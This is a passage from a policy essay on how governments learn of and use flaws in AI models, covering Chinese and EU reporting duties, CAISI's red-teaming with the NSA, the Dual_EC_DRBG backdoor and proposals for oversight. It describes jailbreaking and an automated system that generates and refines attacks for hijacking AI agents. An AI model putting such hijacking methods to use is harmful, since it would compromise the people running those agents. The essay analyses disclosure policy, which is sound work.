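The regulation covers network products, including software, and does not mention AI models. It would cover a bug in the program that serves a Chinese chatbot. A jailbreak is as hard to classify as it is under the American charter, and there seems to be no public ruling. But a cautious Chinese developer that received a report of a serious hijack might well pass it to the ministry rather than risk Alibaba's punishment.

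That possibility complicates the case for telling Chinese developers about flaws. Suppose CAISI finds a way to hijack agents built on Kimi K3 and warns Moonshot privately. Within two days the method could be on its way to the Ministry of State Security, while American companies running downloaded copies have no defence. CAISI would do better to warn those companies first, or to give Moonshot only enough detail to fix the next version. The order of warnings matters much less when the developer is American, and the quickest private report is then usually the safest.

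### Europe's 24-hour reports

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has also required companies to tell governments about some flaws before a patch exists. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix is available (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*). The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams through a single online platform that ENISA runs (ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*).

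More than fifty security experts objected to this in an October 2023 open letter, while the law was still a draft. They feared that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, that some agencies might use it for spying, and that hackers would try to steal it. They asked legislators to ban any use of the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons, but it does not appear to contain that ban.

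The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. An intelligence agency gains less from such a flaw, since at least one other party has it and a patch is probably coming. The agency could still use the flaw for a few days against targets who haven't updated, or learn from it how a rival works. The duty is very new, and no case of misuse has become public.

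Whether the law covers an AI flaw depends on the product. If attackers hijack the AI agent in a code editor that people install, the maker probably has to report it. It is unclear whether a jailbreak typed into a chatbot website must be reported. The EU's separate AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission, but this covers harm that has occurred, not weaknesses found in testing. Neither law requires a European government to disclose a flaw that its own staff find.

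### CAISI and the taskforce behind it

In the United States, a civilian agency tests AI models alongside intelligence officials. The institute that became CAISI formed the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 with the NSA as a founding member, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members red-team models together, and by May 2026 the group included more than ten agencies.

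Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March describe two destinations for the results. Agreements with the leading developers provide for sharing evaluation results confidentially to improve safeguards, and waive the terms of service so that CAISI can jailbreak the models. The taskforce aims to distribute findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space", which for the NSA includes breaking into foreign systems.

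CAISI's findings include attacks it could share, as well as harmless results such as a score for how much a model helps with biology. The slides describe a system that generates ways to hijack AI agents, tests them on a model, and then tries variations of the most successful ones. NIST reported that the system finds strong attacks against leading models. Nobody has shown that CAISI gave such an attack to the NSA for use abroad, but no published rule would have prevented it.

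CAISI has also become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has only an acting director. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre money and influence. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

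Despite the reported pause in its model reviews, the centre still publishes work on methods. On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

| Arrangement | Who learns of a flaw | Who may use it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, software | GCHQ, the NCSC, other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | Intelligence agencies, if the process allows them to retain it | IPCO, by law since 2022 |
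| Britain, AI | UK AISI, the developer and possibly security partners | No published limit | IPCO, but only if GCHQ treats the flaw as an equity |
| China | The industry ministry, then the Ministry of State Security | No published limit on intelligence use | No known outside body |
| European Union | ENISA and national response teams, once attackers exploit the flaw | No explicit ban on intelligence use | No inspector for this purpose |
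| United States, AI | CAISI, the developer and possibly the taskforce's members, or the NSA in its own tests | No published limit | Congress, with little public information |

### The back door in a NIST standard

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published the NSA's work under its own name before, which badly damaged its reputation. In 2006 it published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. One of its methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

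The method uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number gives another point, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse this. At each step the generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It then multiplies *P* by *s*, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next *s*.

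Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one output they can recover the point *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the generator's next secret. They can then predict every later number and work out the keys made from them. An outsider can't calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose those points could have picked *d* first.

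Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, since they couldn't know whether the designers had kept such a number. NIST left the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, the New York Times and other outlets reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had engineered the weakness and had become the standard's sole editor. The NSA has never confirmed that it holds *d*.

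Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the method and reopened the standard for public comment. The 2015 revision dropped the method. Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 accepted that NIST should keep consulting the NSA, as the law requires. But they insisted that NIST needed enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary.

By then the method was in commercial products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in a widely used toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Juniper used the same method in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012 intruders exploited the weakness that had suited American spies by secretly replacing Juniper's *Q* with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper discovered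 this only in 2015.

The loss of trust outlasted the standard. When the NSA proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization, delegates from allied countries resisted, partly because of what Snowden's documents had revealed. The organisation rejected the ciphers in 2018, although outsiders had found no back door in either.

The precedent is imperfect, because the NSA was suspected of planting a weakness, whereas an AI institute mostly finds weaknesses that already exist. But the affair shows that a civilian agency that relies on an intelligence agency for expertise can end up serving it unintentionally. The same could happen in AI without any clever mathematics. If the NSA helped write a public test for agent hijacking and left out a method it was using, developers would build their defences around the methods in the test. There is no evidence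 that this has happened, but a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director would have trouble spotting such an omission.

### Should the NSA decide?

The June 2026 order lets the NSA help set the secret threshold for AI models and decide which models meet it. The government then asks for early access to those models, so an agency that has a use for flaws helps choose which models the government searches before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that nobody outside can catch the NSA's mistakes.

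Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* added that secret decisions are difficult to contest, and that secrecy is central to the NSA's culture. The White House gave critics another example of secrecy in November, when it declined to hand over key documents about the testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the White House had made in September after a freedom of information lawsuit.

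The case for the NSA is that it has the skilled hackers needed to judge whether a model is dangerous at hacking. It can also compare a model's abilities with secret information about foreign attackers. Senator Ted Budd wanted CAISI to resume publishing, but he also wanted it to work with the NSA. His letter, published by his office, mentioned hostile states that might steal American models, corrupt their training data or plant instructions in what the models read. If the threshold were public, a developer or foreign intelligence service would also know exactly how capable a model could be before it attracted attention.

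These are good reasons for the NSA to take part in the tests, but weaker reasons to let it decide alone what to do with the results. In his letter, Budd interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers, although the order doesn't name anyone to make that decision. The Congressional Research Service described the early access as time for agencies to examine models for both "offensive and defensive cyber applications". If both are right, the official who decides what a developer learns also runs an agency that is looking for offensive uses.

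The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres working for the government under long-term contracts, such as MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards as an added check. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their assessments would probably catch technical errors, but would do less about the conflict of interest over secrecy, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and also oversees the NSA. The proposal also wouldn't require anyone to tell a developer about a jailbreak.

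### Rules, inspectors and published figures

The record for software suggests that a written rule does little unless someone enforces it. Most American agencies ignored the 2010 policy for years. China's regulation carried penalties, and the ministry made an example of Alibaba within months. Once the American process was running, its rules had some effect, since the yearly reviews led to some late disclosures.

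The case that outside inspection matters is stronger, though the evidence is thin. The experts who reviewed NIST after 2013 pressed it to depend less on the NSA, and NIST rewrote its procedures for developing cryptographic standards. IPCO's inspectors recommended changes at GCHQ, but outsiders can't see whether GCHQ discloses more flaws as a result.

Publishing figures has had the least effect. There is no evidence that the one count the United States published altered any decision. China's altered dates show that such records need an independent check.

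The biggest changes followed leaks and public scandals. Officials revived the American process around the time of Heartbleed, and NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG only after Snowden's documents reached the press, six years after researchers had explained the danger. Appointing inspectors and publishing figures are attempts to create some of the same pressure without waiting for a leak.

No government has published a disclosure rule specifically for AI flaws, and none publishes how many it finds or reports. Britain could add an inspector most easily, because IPCO already has legal authority over GCHQ's process. GCHQ would only have to confirm that an AI flaw it learns of from UK AISI counts as an equity. That might still take time, since four years passed between GCHQ's invitation to IPCO and the regulations that required inspection.

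It would be easier still for CAISI and UK AISI to each publish how many AI flaws they found in a year, how many they reported to the developer within thirty days, and how many they shared with an intelligence agency before telling the developer. None of these numbers would help an attacker. If an institute found 60 flaws and reported 55, legislators could ask in private about the other five.
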